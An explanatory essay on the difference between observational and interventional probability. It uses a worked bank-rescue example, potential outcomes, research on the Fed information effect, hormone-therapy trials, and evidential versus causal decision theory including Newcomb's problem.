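# Interventional and observational readings of "what happens if we do X?"

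## What is the difference between seeing an action taken and taking it?

The question "what happens if we do X?" has two readings. On the observational reading, it means how likely an outcome is in cases where somebody does X. Statisticians write this as P(outcome | X), the probability of the outcome given X. On the interventional reading, it means how likely the outcome is if someone imposes X, regardless of what would otherwise have determined whether X happened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the notation for this, P(outcome | do(X)), in the 1990s.

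For many actions, the observational and interventional readings give the same answer. They differ when the decision to do X depends on something that also affects the outcome. For example, ambulances go where people are dying, but nobody concludes that fewer ambulances would mean fewer deaths. The same mistake is easy to make with less familiar subjects, and the error can be large enough to make a helpful action look harmful.

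### The bank example

Suppose a regulator can rescue banks with public money. 30% of the banks are weak and 70% are sound, and only the regulator, who has read their books, knows which are which. The regulator rescues 80% of the weak banks and 10% of the sound ones. Weak banks fail 40% of the time with a rescue and 60% without one, while sound banks fail 1% of the time with a rescue and 2% without. These numbers are made up so that a rescue helps both kinds of bank.

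With 10,000 such banks the arithmetic comes out in whole numbers:

| | Weak | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Banks the regulator rescues | 2,400 | 700 | 3,100 |
| Failures among them | 960 | 7 | 967 |
| Banks the regulator leaves alone | 600 | 6,300 | 6,900 |
| Failures among them | 360 | 126 | 486 |

A predictor (a forecaster, a market or an AI model) that has the records of rescues and failures but has never seen the banks' books can use only the right-hand column. Of the 3,100 rescued banks, 967 failed (31.2%), and of the 6,900 others, 486 failed (7.0%). These percentages are conditional probabilities, meaning proportions within a subgroup, here the share of failures among the banks the regulator rescued and among those it left alone. They correctly answer the question on its observational reading. A forecaster who knows only that the regulator has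 rescued a bank should put its chance of failure at 31.2%, and that estimate will prove right over many rescued banks.

Under the interventional reading, someone picks a bank without regard to its condition and rescues it. The bank has a 30% chance of being weak, like any bank in the population, so its chance of failing is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.01, or 12.7%. If they withhold the rescue instead, the chance is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 19.4%. A rescue therefore cuts the risk of failure by 6.7 percentage points, but anyone who treats the difference between the two observational figures as the effect will conclude that a rescue raises the risk by 24.2 points.

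The same four failure rates go into both calculations. What changes is the mix of banks. Weak banks are 30% of the population, but they are 77.4% of the banks the regulator rescues (2,400 of 3,100) and only 8.7% of those it leaves alone (600 of 6,900). Side by side:

P(fail | rescue) = 0.774 × 0.40 + 0.226 × 0.01 = 0.312

P(fail | do(rescue)) = 0.300 × 0.40 + 0.700 × 0.01 = 0.127

P(fail | no rescue) = 0.087 × 0.60 + 0.913 × 0.02 = 0.070

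P(fail | do(no rescue)) = 0.300 × 0.60 + 0.700 × 0.02 = 0.194

In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) suppose that aspirin halves five-year mortality, but that people on aspirin die at 1.5 times the rate of people not on it because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients at high risk of cardiovascular death. A doctor who stops prescribing aspirin because of the second figure, they remark, "will be sued for malpractice". The bank example follows the same pattern and is somewhat more extreme, since a rescue cuts the risk of failure by about a third, but rescued banks fail more than four times as often as the rest.

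### Confounders, causal graphs and do(X)

The bank's condition is a confounder, something that influences both the decision and the outcome. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, describe this difficulty in learning by watching another agent. The observer cannot tell whether the agent's action caused a response or whether the events that triggered the action also caused the response. If a patient vomits after taking a drug, for example, the cause could be the drug or the illness it was prescribed for.

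Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that a confounder cannot be defined statistically, for example as anything that correlates with both the action and the outcome. One of his counterexamples is a variable on the path from the action to the outcome. A rescued bank has more cash in its vaults a month later, and banks with more cash fail less, so cash after the rescue correlates with both the rescue and survival. But the cash is part of how the rescue works, so an analyst who compared only banks with equal cash a month later would remove some of the effect under study.

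To keep such cases apart one needs a way to write down what influences what. A causal graph does this with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The bank example needs three nodes and three arrows:

- condition → rescue (the regulator looks at the books before deciding);
- condition → failure (weak banks fail more);
- rescue → failure (public money keeps some banks alive).

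The missing arrows matter at least as much. As Pearl points out, drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, but leaving one out assumes there is none. This graph has no arrow from rescue to condition, so it assumes that "weak" and "sound" describe the bank before the regulator steps in. It also has no fourth node, so it assumes that nothing else influences both rescues and failures. If the regulator tended to rescue banks with friends in government, and those friends also helped banks survive, the graph would be wrong and so would the 12.7%.

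In the graph, do(X) means removing every arrow that points into X, setting X to the chosen value, and leaving everything else unchanged. For do(rescue), this removes the arrow from condition to rescue, because the bank's books no longer affect whether it gets the money. The arrows into failure stay. Each variable in the graph also has an equation, and Pearl replaces the one that determines X with one that sets X to a constant.

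This turns into arithmetic as follows. The probability of any combination of condition, decision and outcome is a product with one factor for each node:

P(condition, rescue, failure) = P(condition) × P(rescue | condition) × P(failure | condition, rescue)

Intervening on the rescue removes the middle factor, which describes how the regulator chooses. This leaves P(condition) × P(failure | condition, rescue), which Pearl calls the truncated factorization. Summing it over weak and sound banks gives 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 12.7%, as before. Ordinary conditioning keeps the middle factor, so learning that a bank was rescued raises the probability that it is weak from 30% to 77.4%.

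Galles and Pearl illustrate the same point with a garden sprinkler that people run mostly in dry seasons. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season by doing so. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) describe conditioning as restricting attention to the cases where the sprinkler happened to be on, and intervening as asking about all cases after somebody acts.

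Cutting the arrow is valid only if the other mechanisms stay the same. The calculation assumes that a weak bank fails 40% of the time after a rescue, no matter who chose the rescue or why. That might not hold if depositors know that this regulator mostly rescues weak banks and withdraw their money when they hear of a rescue. Part of a rescue's effect then depends on what people infer from it, and the effect would change if everyone knew that the regulator had begun to rescue banks at random. Pearl and others call mechanisms that survive such changes autonomous. In the bank example the mechanisms are autonomous by stipulation, but in a real case someone has to argue that they are.

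The two readings agree if the graph lacks either arrow out of the confounder, the bank's condition. If the regulator rescued 31% of weak banks and 31% of sound ones, there would be no arrow from condition to rescue. Weak banks would then make up 30% of rescued banks, the same as their share of all banks, and P(fail | rescue) would equal P(fail | do(rescue)) at 12.7%. If weak and sound banks failed at the same rates, there would be no arrow from condition to failure, and the readings would agree however strongly the regulator favored one group.

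We cannot tell from the records of rescues and failures whether those arrows exist. In another country, all banks might be alike and the regulator might choose which ones to rescue at random. If a rescue there caused enough alarm to raise the risk of failure from 7.0% to 31.2%, the records would match those in the bank example, with the same 967 failures among 3,100 rescued banks and 486 among the other 6,900. Banning rescues would be the right policy in that country. Pearl's principle is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

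### Potential outcomes

Statisticians and epidemiologists often make the distinction without graphs, using potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a case would have under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Each bank has one potential outcome with a rescue and one without, and the effect of the rescue on that bank is the difference between them. The idea goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on experiments. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) presents it as "Rubin's model", after the statistician Donald Rubin, who applied it to the study of causes more generally.

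Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to an alternative, so "the effect of a rescue" means its effect compared with another specific course of action, here doing nothing. He also counts something as a cause only if it could have been different for the case in question, so a student's schooling can be a cause of a test score but the student's race cannot.

Nobody ever sees both potential outcomes of the same bank, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In a made-up example, though, we can fill in the missing outcomes. The regulator rescued 3,100 banks, of which 2,400 were weak and 700 sound. Without their rescues, 1,440 + 14 = 1,454 of them would have failed. Of the 6,900 banks it left alone, 240 + 63 = 303 would have failed with a rescue.

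| | Failures with a rescue | Failures without a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| The 3,100 banks the regulator rescued | 967 (on record) | 1,454 (nobody sees these) |
| The 6,900 banks it left alone | 303 (nobody sees these) | 486 (on record) |
| All 10,000 banks | 1,270 | 1,940 |

The interventional answers, 12.7% and 19.4%, are the bottom row divided by 10,000. The observational answers are the two recorded cells, each divided by the size of its group. Holland distinguishes the average of a potential outcome over everybody from its average over only those who received that treatment, and the two need not be equal. He calls the difference between the two recorded rates the "prima facie" causal effect, to separate it from the real one.

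The table also shows where the misleading 24.2 points come from. Without rescue, 46.9% of the rescued banks would have failed (1,454 of 3,100), compared with 7.0% of the banks the regulator left alone. The rescues did not cause this 39.9-point difference. They reduced it by 15.7 points, by lowering the rescued banks' failure rate from 46.9% to 31.2%, which leaves 24.2. Holland derives a formula of this kind for treatments that have the same effect on every case. Here a rescue lowers the risk of failure by 20 points for a weak bank and one point for a sound one, so 15.7 is the average effect on the banks the regulator chose to rescue. It is more than twice the 6.7-point effect for banks in general because the regulator spends most of its money on weak banks, which benefit most. This effect on those who got the treatment is a third quantity, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the effect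 on banks in general.

Selection can also produce an apparent effect where there is none. Hernán and Robins describe a hypothetical population of 20 people, Zeus's extended family, in which heart transplants make no difference on average because ten people would die if everyone had one and ten would die if nobody did. Thirteen people actually receive a transplant and seven of them die, while three of the other seven die. The risk of death is 54% with a transplant and 43% without, and the whole difference comes from who received one.

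They also state two conditions that a potential outcome must meet to be well defined, and bank rescues may not meet either. First, there must be only one version of the action, or all versions must have the same result. A rescue can be a loan, a forced merger or a state takeover, so "what happens if we rescue this bank?" has no single answer until someone specifies which. Second, one case's outcome must not depend on what is done with the others. This is doubtful for banks that lend to each other, because one bank's failure can cause another's, so the chance that a bank fails with a rescue depends on which other banks are rescued. The bank example sets these complications aside. In a real banking system, it would be safest to read the 12.7% as a claim about a single bank, and to be wary of using it to forecast what would happen if the regulator rescued all of them.

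The two languages are equivalent here. Pearl notes that P(Y = y | do(X = x)) equals the probability that the potential outcome of Y under x is y, and in the bank example the truncated product and the bottom row of the table both give 12.7%. *Single World Intervention Graphs (SWIGs)* (Richardson, 2013) combines the two languages in one graph by splitting the action's node in two. One half represents what the regulator would have decided and the other what someone imposes, and the potential outcomes then appear as nodes.

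### Who has to care

The difference matters to anyone who bases a decision on a conditional forecast, such as "if the government does X, the probability of Y is p". Galles and Pearl give the example that higher taxes may precede a recession because they cause it, or because the officials who raised them had already seen the economic indicators. A forecast that a recession is likely "if taxes go up" may therefore be right about the cases in which taxes go up without showing that leaving taxes alone would make a recession less likely. Conversely, an investor who wants to know what to expect now that taxes have gone up needs the observational probability, and an estimate of the tax rise's effect alone would be misleading.

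The distinction also matters for a proposal in AI safety. Some researchers have suggested building highly capable AI systems as oracles, which only answer questions, because they would be safer advisers than systems that act. People would decide what to do with each answer, and the system would have no plans to carry out. Even if this is right, it doesn't settle whether an oracle asked "what happens if we do X?" is predicting what follows when X is observed or what follows when someone brings X about.

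Suppose a finance ministry without access to the regulator's books asks an oracle the bank question. All the oracle knows about banks is the record of rescues and failures. It replies that a bank fails 31.2% of the time if it gets a rescue and 7.0% of the time if it does not. Both figures are accurate on the observational reading, and the oracle has no aims in the matter. The ministry mistakes them for the effects of the two options and bans rescues. Under the ban, 1,940 of the 10,000 banks fail, up from 1,453 under the regulator's old practice.

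Whether the two readings give different answers depends on what the oracle knows. If it had seen the same books as the regulator, it could have answered for each bank separately. For a weak bank, it would have put the risk at 40% with a rescue and 60% without, on both the observational and interventional readings.

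## Why does a decision reveal what the decision-maker knows?

People act on what they know and what they want, so learning that someone has acted is evidence about both. The regulator in the bank example rescues 80% of weak banks and 10% of sound ones. Before any news, the odds that a bank is weak are 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, news of a rescue multiplies those odds by eight. They become 24 to 7, a probability of 77.4%. If the regulator leaves the bank alone, the odds fall to 2 to 21, or 8.7%.

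The strength of a rescue as evidence that a bank is weak depends only on the ratio between the two rescue rates. If a more sparing regulator rescued 8% of weak banks and 1% of sound ones, a rescue would still raise the probability that the bank is weak from 30% to 77.4%. Leaving a bank alone would lower that probability only to 28.5%. Taking a rare and drastic step can therefore reveal much more about the situation than not taking it.

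### Splitting the gap into effect and selection

Rescued banks fail 24.2 points more often than the others, and a rescue lowers the risk for a bank in general by 6.7 points. The rest of the gap, 30.9 points, comes from selection, meaning which banks end up in which group:

observed gap (+24.2) = effect (−6.7) + selection (+30.9)

The selection part has one piece for each group. Rescued banks fail 31.2% of the time, 18.5 points more than the 12.7% for an imposed rescue. Banks left alone fail 7.0% of the time, 12.4 points less than the 19.4% for an imposed refusal. Each piece is a product of two numbers:

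18.5 points = (77.4% − 30%) × (40% − 1%)

12.4 points = (30% − 8.7%) × (60% − 2%)

The first bracket is how much learning the decision changes the probability that the bank is weak. The second is how much the bank's weakness affects the outcome, given the regulator's decision. If either is zero, their product is zero, which is the case where an arrow is missing from the causal graph.

This section splits the 24.2 points using the 6.7-point effect on banks in general, whereas the previous section split them using the 15.7-point effect on the banks the regulator chose.

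Changing only the regulator's habits, and leaving the four failure rates alone, shows how much the observed gap depends on them:

| Share of weak / sound banks rescued | Failures among rescued banks | Failures among the others | Observed gap | Selection part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 40.0% | 2.0% | +38.0 | +44.7 |
| 80% / 10% | 31.2% | 7.0% | +24.2 | +30.9 |
| 40% / 25% | 16.9% | 16.8% | +0.1 | +6.8 |
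| 31% / 31% | 12.7% | 19.4% | −6.7 | 0 |
| 10% / 80% | 3.0% | 40.2% | −37.2 | −30.5 |

The effect of a rescue is −6.7 points in every row. In this table, a regulator with perfect judgment about which banks need help produces the record that most misleads an outsider who wants to know whether rescues work. Rescues look useless when the regulator mildly favors weak banks, and more than five times as effective as they are when it mostly rescues sound ones.

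### Knowledge, motives and public causes

The regulator's decisions are informative because it has read books that the predictor has not. A decision can also reveal a motive. In an example from the debate over prediction markets, a forecaster thinks that Elon Musk is a slightly poor chief executive of Tesla and that replacing him would raise the share price a little. The forecaster has also heard a rumor, invented for the example, that Robyn Denholm, the chair of Tesla's board, hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumor would become much more believable, and a chair who wanted to ruin Musk might also damage Tesla. So the forecaster should expect a lower share price on hearing that she has fired him, even though the firing on its own would raise it.

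A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the rumor has a 10% chance of being true, and Denholm fires Musk with probability 90% if it is true and 5% if it is not. The shares are worth 100 if nothing happens, firing Musk adds 2, and a vengeful chair takes off 30 by other means whether or not she fires him. News of a firing raises the probability of the rumor from 10% to 67%, so the expected price is 82. If Musk stays, it is 99.7. But if someone else imposed the choice, the expected price would be 99 with a firing and 97 without. Firing Musk therefore raises the price by 2 points, but comparing the expected prices after Denholm's own decision makes it look as if firing him lowers the price by nearly 18.

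This forecaster could have every internal document at Tesla and still make the mistake, because the missing fact is about Denholm. The regulator's rescue reveals knowledge about a condition the bank already has, while Denholm's decision reveals motives that bear on what she will do next. A forecast of nuclear war "if the president orders a no-fly zone" has the same problem, because some of the risk comes from aircraft shooting at each other and some from the other intentions the order suggests the president has.

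The problem can arise even if the board has no secrets or hidden motives. Tesla's shares might slump, for example, and the board might fire Musk because of it. The low price would then accompany the firing but not result from it. A forecaster can remove part of the problem by asking about a firing next week and a price six months from now, since the later price cannot cause the earlier firing. But anything that happens during the week can still influence both. A forecaster predicting today what the price will be if the board fires Musk next week therefore has to allow for whatever might prompt the firing.

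### What forecasters learn from a rise in interest rates

Economists have tried for decades to measure how much the decisions of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reveal about what it knows. The Fed raises interest rates to slow the economy and hold down prices. A surprise increase should therefore lead forecasters to expect lower growth and, eventually, lower inflation, but some studies have found the opposite.

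Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, looked for each link in the mechanism separately, mainly with inflation forecasts. The Federal Reserve's staff prepare a forecast before each meeting of the committee that sets rates, and the public sees it only five years later. Romer and Romer compared staff forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with commercial ones. When the two disagreed, actual inflation typically differed from the commercial forecast by about as much as the staff forecast did. Anyone who had both forecasts would have done best to ignore the commercial one, so the Federal Reserve had private knowledge about inflation.

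They then asked whether its actions revealed that knowledge. When it raised its target rate by one percentage point, its inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above the commercial ones, although this estimate was only marginally significant. Commercial forecasters responded by raising their inflation forecasts by between 0.1 and 0.2 points for each one-point rise in the target.

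The best-known result for growth comes from Nakamura and Steinsson's 2013 working paper *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, revised in 2018. They measured how much interest rate futures moved in the 30 minutes around each scheduled announcement. Prices at the start of that window should already reflect all public information, so any movement should be a reaction to the announcement. They compared these surprises with changes in the monthly Blue Chip survey, which polls about 50 professional forecasters. Between 1995 and 2014, a surprise that pushed rates up by one point was associated with a rise of 1.01 points in expected growth over the following year (standard error 0.32). The surprises had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 points, so a typical one was associated with a change of about 0.05 points in the growth forecast.

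Nakamura and Steinsson argue that people who see an unexpected rise in interest rates conclude that the Federal Reserve thinks the economy is stronger than they had thought. Economists call this the Fed information effect. In support, Nakamura and Steinsson found that surprise rises tended to come when the Fed staff's growth forecast was above the Blue Chip forecast, and that the two forecasts tended to converge afterwards.

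They warn against concluding that the rate rise caused all the growth that forecasters now expected. Much of the good news would have come out anyway, and in their model most of the rise in output would have occurred without the announcement. This corresponds to the selection part of the bank example. But the model also includes a real effect of the disclosure. People who hear good news sooner spend more sooner, and by their estimates this is enough to make a surprise rate rise increase output slightly. When onlookers draw conclusions from a decision and act on them, the results of those actions are among the decision's effects.

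Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, think that the forecasters and the Federal Reserve were mostly reacting to the same public news. Forecasters answer the Blue Chip survey in the first few days of the month, but the committee's announcement comes on the 17th on average. Jobs figures, inflation figures and two weeks of stock prices arrive in between. If the news is good, the Federal Reserve raises rates and the forecasters raise their growth forecasts, even if they learn nothing from the announcement. The dates that contributed most to the original result fit this explanation. They fall in four months when the economy was plainly weakening (including March 2001 and January 2008) and four when it was strengthening.

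Using the same dates as Nakamura and Steinsson, Bauer and Swanson got a similar figure, 0.92. Over a longer period, 1990 to 2019, it fell to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. When they added the economic news to the calculation, it became −0.59 (standard error 0.26), which has the sign textbook economics predicts. In July 2019 they also asked all 52 Blue Chip forecasters how they revise their growth forecasts after a surprise rate rise. Of the 36 who replied, 18 said they revise them downward, 13 said they do not revise them, five said it depends, and none said upward. One of the five said they would ask themselves, "Does the Fed know something?"

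Bauer and Swanson concede that professional forecasters might be too proud to admit to learning from the central bank, and that the ordinary effect could be masking a small information effect. They also have to explain why public news from before an announcement predicts the surprise, which should not happen if markets have already taken the news into account. They argue that investors repeatedly underestimated how strongly the Federal Reserve would respond to news.

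Others have since challenged that explanation. In *Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn’t Speak*, Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026) studied interest rate movements in the half hour around the release of inflation and jobs figures, when investors are learning about the economy and not directly about the Federal Reserve. Earlier public news predicted those movements too, in much the same way, but did not predict movements at randomly chosen times on the same days. They take this as support for an information channel, but describe the two accounts as largely "observationally equivalent". Ricco and Savini (2025) also favor the information channel in *Decomposing Monetary Policy Surprises*. In *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks*, Jarocinski and Karadi (2025) find both effects in daily data, but find that only the information effect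 matters much at the monthly scale.

In his slides *The Past, Present, and Future of the "Fed Information Effect"*, Swanson (2025) accepts that there may be an occasional effect but sees "overwhelming evidence" against a large and constant one. He adds that forecasts implied by prices on Kalshi, a US prediction market, have fallen after surprise tightening since 2021, as the textbooks predict. Swanson is a party to the dispute, but a large and constant effect is hard to reconcile with the change of sign and the absence of forecasters who say they revise upward. Romer and Romer's finding has also weakened. According to Bauer and Swanson, later work traced the central bank's advantage in forecasting inflation to a single episode, its fight against inflation in the early 1980s.

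Whichever side is right, the upward revisions in the raw data do not measure what higher interest rates do to growth, because the state of the economy influenced both the decision and the forecasts. It remains unclear how often the forecasters learned about that state from the decision.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The regulator's choices make a useful action look harmful. When the people who choose an action would have done well anyway, the action looks better than it is. In the bottom row of the table above, this exaggerates a real benefit, but it can also make a useless or harmful action look beneficial. The standard medical example is hormone replacement therapy, which relieves symptoms of menopause and which many doctors once thought also protected women's hearts. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a review of cases in which trials and other studies disagreed, traces the rise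 and fall of that belief. US prescriptions grew from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. In 1998, researchers pooled the observational studies, which compare women who chose the therapy with women who did not. They reported that users of combined estrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease, and users of estrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk.

The Women's Health Initiative tested the combined therapy by randomly assigning more than 16,000 women to the hormones or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years, the rate of coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as high in the hormone group as in the placebo group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 1.63, so the evidence of harm was not overwhelming, but a one-third reduction was well outside that range.

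With ratios, effect and selection multiply instead of adding. If hormones also multiplied the risk by 1.29 for the women in the observational studies, selection must account for a factor of about 0.51, because 1.29 × 0.51 is 0.66. The women who chose hormones would then have had only about half as much heart disease as the others even without taking them. That is a large difference, but the closest ends of the two confidence intervals (0.84 and 1.02) give a factor of only 0.82.

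Some selection of this kind is likely. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* (2005) notes that women's ideas about youth and femininity strongly influence the choice of hormone therapy, and that these ideas may be associated with unmeasured differences in health. One study that adjusted for socioeconomic status got results close to those of the trials. A woman's choice was evidence about circumstances that affected her risk, even if she had no private knowledge about her heart.

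But selection may not be the whole explanation. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026), most women in the trial began treatment long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already high. Later subgroup analyses suggested that women who are younger or closer to menopause might respond differently, which researchers call the timing hypothesis. If it is right, the results differ partly because the studies correctly measured effects in different women. The evidence for it is weaker than the trial's main result because it comes from dividing up the trial after the fact, which leaves fewer cases in each group and more opportunity for chance differences. The trial's separate estrogen-only arm, which continued until 2004, also showed no significant increase in coronary heart disease, and its roughly neutral result is closer to the earlier studies' 0.70.

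The way researchers counted time could also have contributed. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (2024) reports a common criticism of the observational studies, that they compared years on hormones with years off them, whereas the trial followed women from the day they started. Suppose a drug does its harm in the first year. Women who have a heart attack and stop taking it are missing from the later years of use, which come from women who tolerated the drug. A comparison dominated by long-term users will then miss much of the harm. To answer "what happens if I start?", a study needs to follow women from their first day on the drug.

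### When the two readings agree

The two readings give the same answer if, given everything the predictor knows, the decision carries no further news about the potential outcomes. Statisticians call this condition ignorability. Writing K for what the predictor knows and "fail with rescue" for the potential outcome, the reasoning takes three steps:

P(fail | rescue, K) = P(fail with rescue | rescue, K)

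P(fail with rescue | rescue, K) = P(fail with rescue | K)

P(fail with rescue | K) = P(fail | do(rescue), K)

The first line holds because the outcome we observe for a rescued bank is its outcome with a rescue. The second line is the condition itself, that learning of the rescue doesn't change the prediction of that outcome once the predictor has taken K into account. The third line is the equivalence between potential outcomes and do(X) that Pearl describes. The condition must also hold for the outcome without a rescue if the predictor is to get the difference between the two options right.

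In the bank example, a predictor who knows only the overall record fails the test, because 31.2% of the rescued banks fail, but only 4.4% of the banks left alone (303 of 6,900) would have failed if rescued. A predictor who has read the banks' books passes the test.

The condition depends on whether the decision rests on something the predictor doesn't know that is relevant to the outcome. The predictor does not need to be good at forecasting. If neither the regulator nor the predictor could tell weak banks from sound ones, the condition would hold, and both would be equally uncertain about any particular bank. That is why Nakamura and Steinsson distinguish surprises from the Federal Reserve's systematic responses to public information. The systematic responses have no information effect because everyone already has the information. For the condition to hold in Denholm's case, the predictor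 would have to know about her feelings and plans, or her choice would have to be independent of them.

K also has to consist of facts from before the decision, which excludes, for example, the cash a bank holds a month after its rescue. Nobody can confirm the condition from the records alone, so anyone who relies on it has to justify it by how the decision-maker decides.

A predictor who knows most of what the decision-maker knows can still make most of the error. Suppose the predictor has never seen the banks' books but has credit ratings that correctly classify four out of five weak banks and four out of five sound ones. Within each rating, the regulator still picks out the weak banks, because it can see which ratings are wrong. Among the poorly rated banks, 37.3% of the rescued ones fail, against 18.0% of those not rescued, even though a rescue lowers the risk in that group from 38.6%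 to 25.6%. Averaged over both ratings, the observed gap is +17.1 points and the selection part is 23.8, down from 30.9. The ratings remove less than a quarter of the selection part, and a predictor who relies on them would still conclude that rescues make banks fail.

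## Which of the two answers should guide a decision?

When somebody else has made the decision, the observational answer is usually the one to use. A depositor who hears that the regulator has rescued their bank, and knows nothing else about it, should put its chance of failure at 31.2%, because this regulator looks at a bank's books before deciding whether to rescue it. Suppose the depositor has $100,000 in the bank, would lose $40,000 of it in a failure, and can withdraw the money today for a penalty of $8,000. Leaving it there costs 0.312 × $40,000 on average, or about $12,500, so the depositor should pay the penalty. Someone who used the interventional 12.7% would expect to lose only about $5,100 and would wrongly leave the money in.

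The depositor still has to think causally about the withdrawal, which they control, while taking the rescue as given. One small withdrawal hardly changes the bank's chance of failing, so the 31.2% applies whether or not they withdraw.

Anyone who forecasts or bets on other people's choices is in the depositor's position. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, imagines an econometrician called Alex who can bet on whether a Mr. Kane will earn more than $100,000 a year. We can't infer which side of the bet Alex would prefer after forcing him through college from the side she prefers after seeing him choose to earn a degree. Both bets are reasonable to consider, and Alex needs a separate probability for each.

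### Two ways to weigh an act

Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use when choosing how to act. Both sides rate an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), uses P(outcome | act), the probabilities one would have on learning that one had performed the act. Causal decision theory uses weights that reflect what the act would bring about.

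The causal rule goes back to a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in May 1972. In *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), Stalnaker says that deliberation compares what will happen if we do one thing with what would happen if we did another. An act can be evidence for a good outcome without contributing to it, and he writes that "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act. Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), where they distinguished an act's news value (V) from its usefulness in attaining one's goals (U).

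Lewis's version is the easiest to compare with the bank example. He lists the possible ways in which the things the agent cares about might depend on the act, and calls these dependency hypotheses. If K stands for such a hypothesis, the two sums are:

V(act) = sum over K of P(K | act) × value of the act if K is true

U(act) = sum over K of P(K) × value of the act if K is true

The two hypotheses are that the bank is weak and that it is sound, because a rescue changes the risk differently in each case. Lewis's causal sum weights them 30% and 70% whether or not there is a rescue, which gives a risk of 12.7% with a rescue and 19.4% without. The evidential sum uses weights that depend on the act, and for someone whose only information is the regulator's record it gives 31.2% with a rescue and 7.0% without. The causal sum is therefore the truncated factorization, and the evidential sum is ordinary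 conditioning.

The evidential theory is simpler because it needs only probabilities and values, while the causal theory also needs causation, which philosophers have had great trouble defining. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, grants that the noncausal theory is "simple, elegant, powerful", but objects that it recommends "managing the news", which means acting to get good news about things one cannot influence. Jeffrey himself came to think that causal decision theory gave the right answers, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Ellery Eells's book *Rational Decision and Causality*.

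### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast your choice, and put the million in box B only if the forecast was that you would take only box B.

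| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential sums are:

Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The causal theorist answers that the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty. Whatever your probability q that it is full, taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Taking both boxes therefore dominates taking only box B, meaning that it does better in every possible state.

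With these prizes, the evidential calculation favors taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

Most people who take one box point to the results. Nearly everyone who took only box B left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. People who take both boxes reply that the millionaires were given a better choice to begin with, between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and turned down the larger sum. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the millionaires with business-class passengers, who are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

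The same textbook has an argument for two boxes that I find harder to answer than dominance stated abstractly.

ly Suppose a friend has seen inside box B and will signal which choice would leave you better off. If the box is empty, the friend will signal "both", and if it is full, the friend will also signal "both". You know the advice before you get it, so you might as well follow it without the friend.

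Oddly, evidential reasoning can also recommend paying to avoid information relevant to a choice. Suppose the predictor will show you what is in box B before you choose, unless you pay $100,000 to keep it shut. Once you have seen inside, both theories recommend taking both boxes, and people who take both average $11,000. Keeping the box shut and taking only box B is worth $990,000 less the fee, or $890,000, so an evidential decision theorist will pay.

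Nozick found that people "divide almost evenly" on Newcomb's problem, with many on each side thinking the other half is being silly. When Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American*, his readers' letters favored one box by 5 to 2, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Professional philosophers lean slightly toward taking both. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

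Both sides can agree about what to believe after the choice. Stalnaker would take both boxes and then bet that box B is empty. He thinks the observational probability is the right guide to that bet. He also thinks it gives him no reason to regret his choice, because choosing differently would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

### The smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem is far-fetched, so philosophers looked for a case with the same structure and a clearer answer. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and that smoking itself was harmless. Smoking does cause cancer, but should someone who believed the companies smoke, if they enjoy it a little and very much want to avoid cancer?

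*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns a value of 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to smoking with cancer, and −10 to cancer without smoking. Your probability of cancer is 80% if you smoke and 20% if you do not, and the gene accounts for the whole difference. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so the evidential theory appears to recommend abstaining. The causal calculation makes smoking better by 1 whatever your chance of having the gene, and nearly everyone agrees that a person with these beliefs should smoke.

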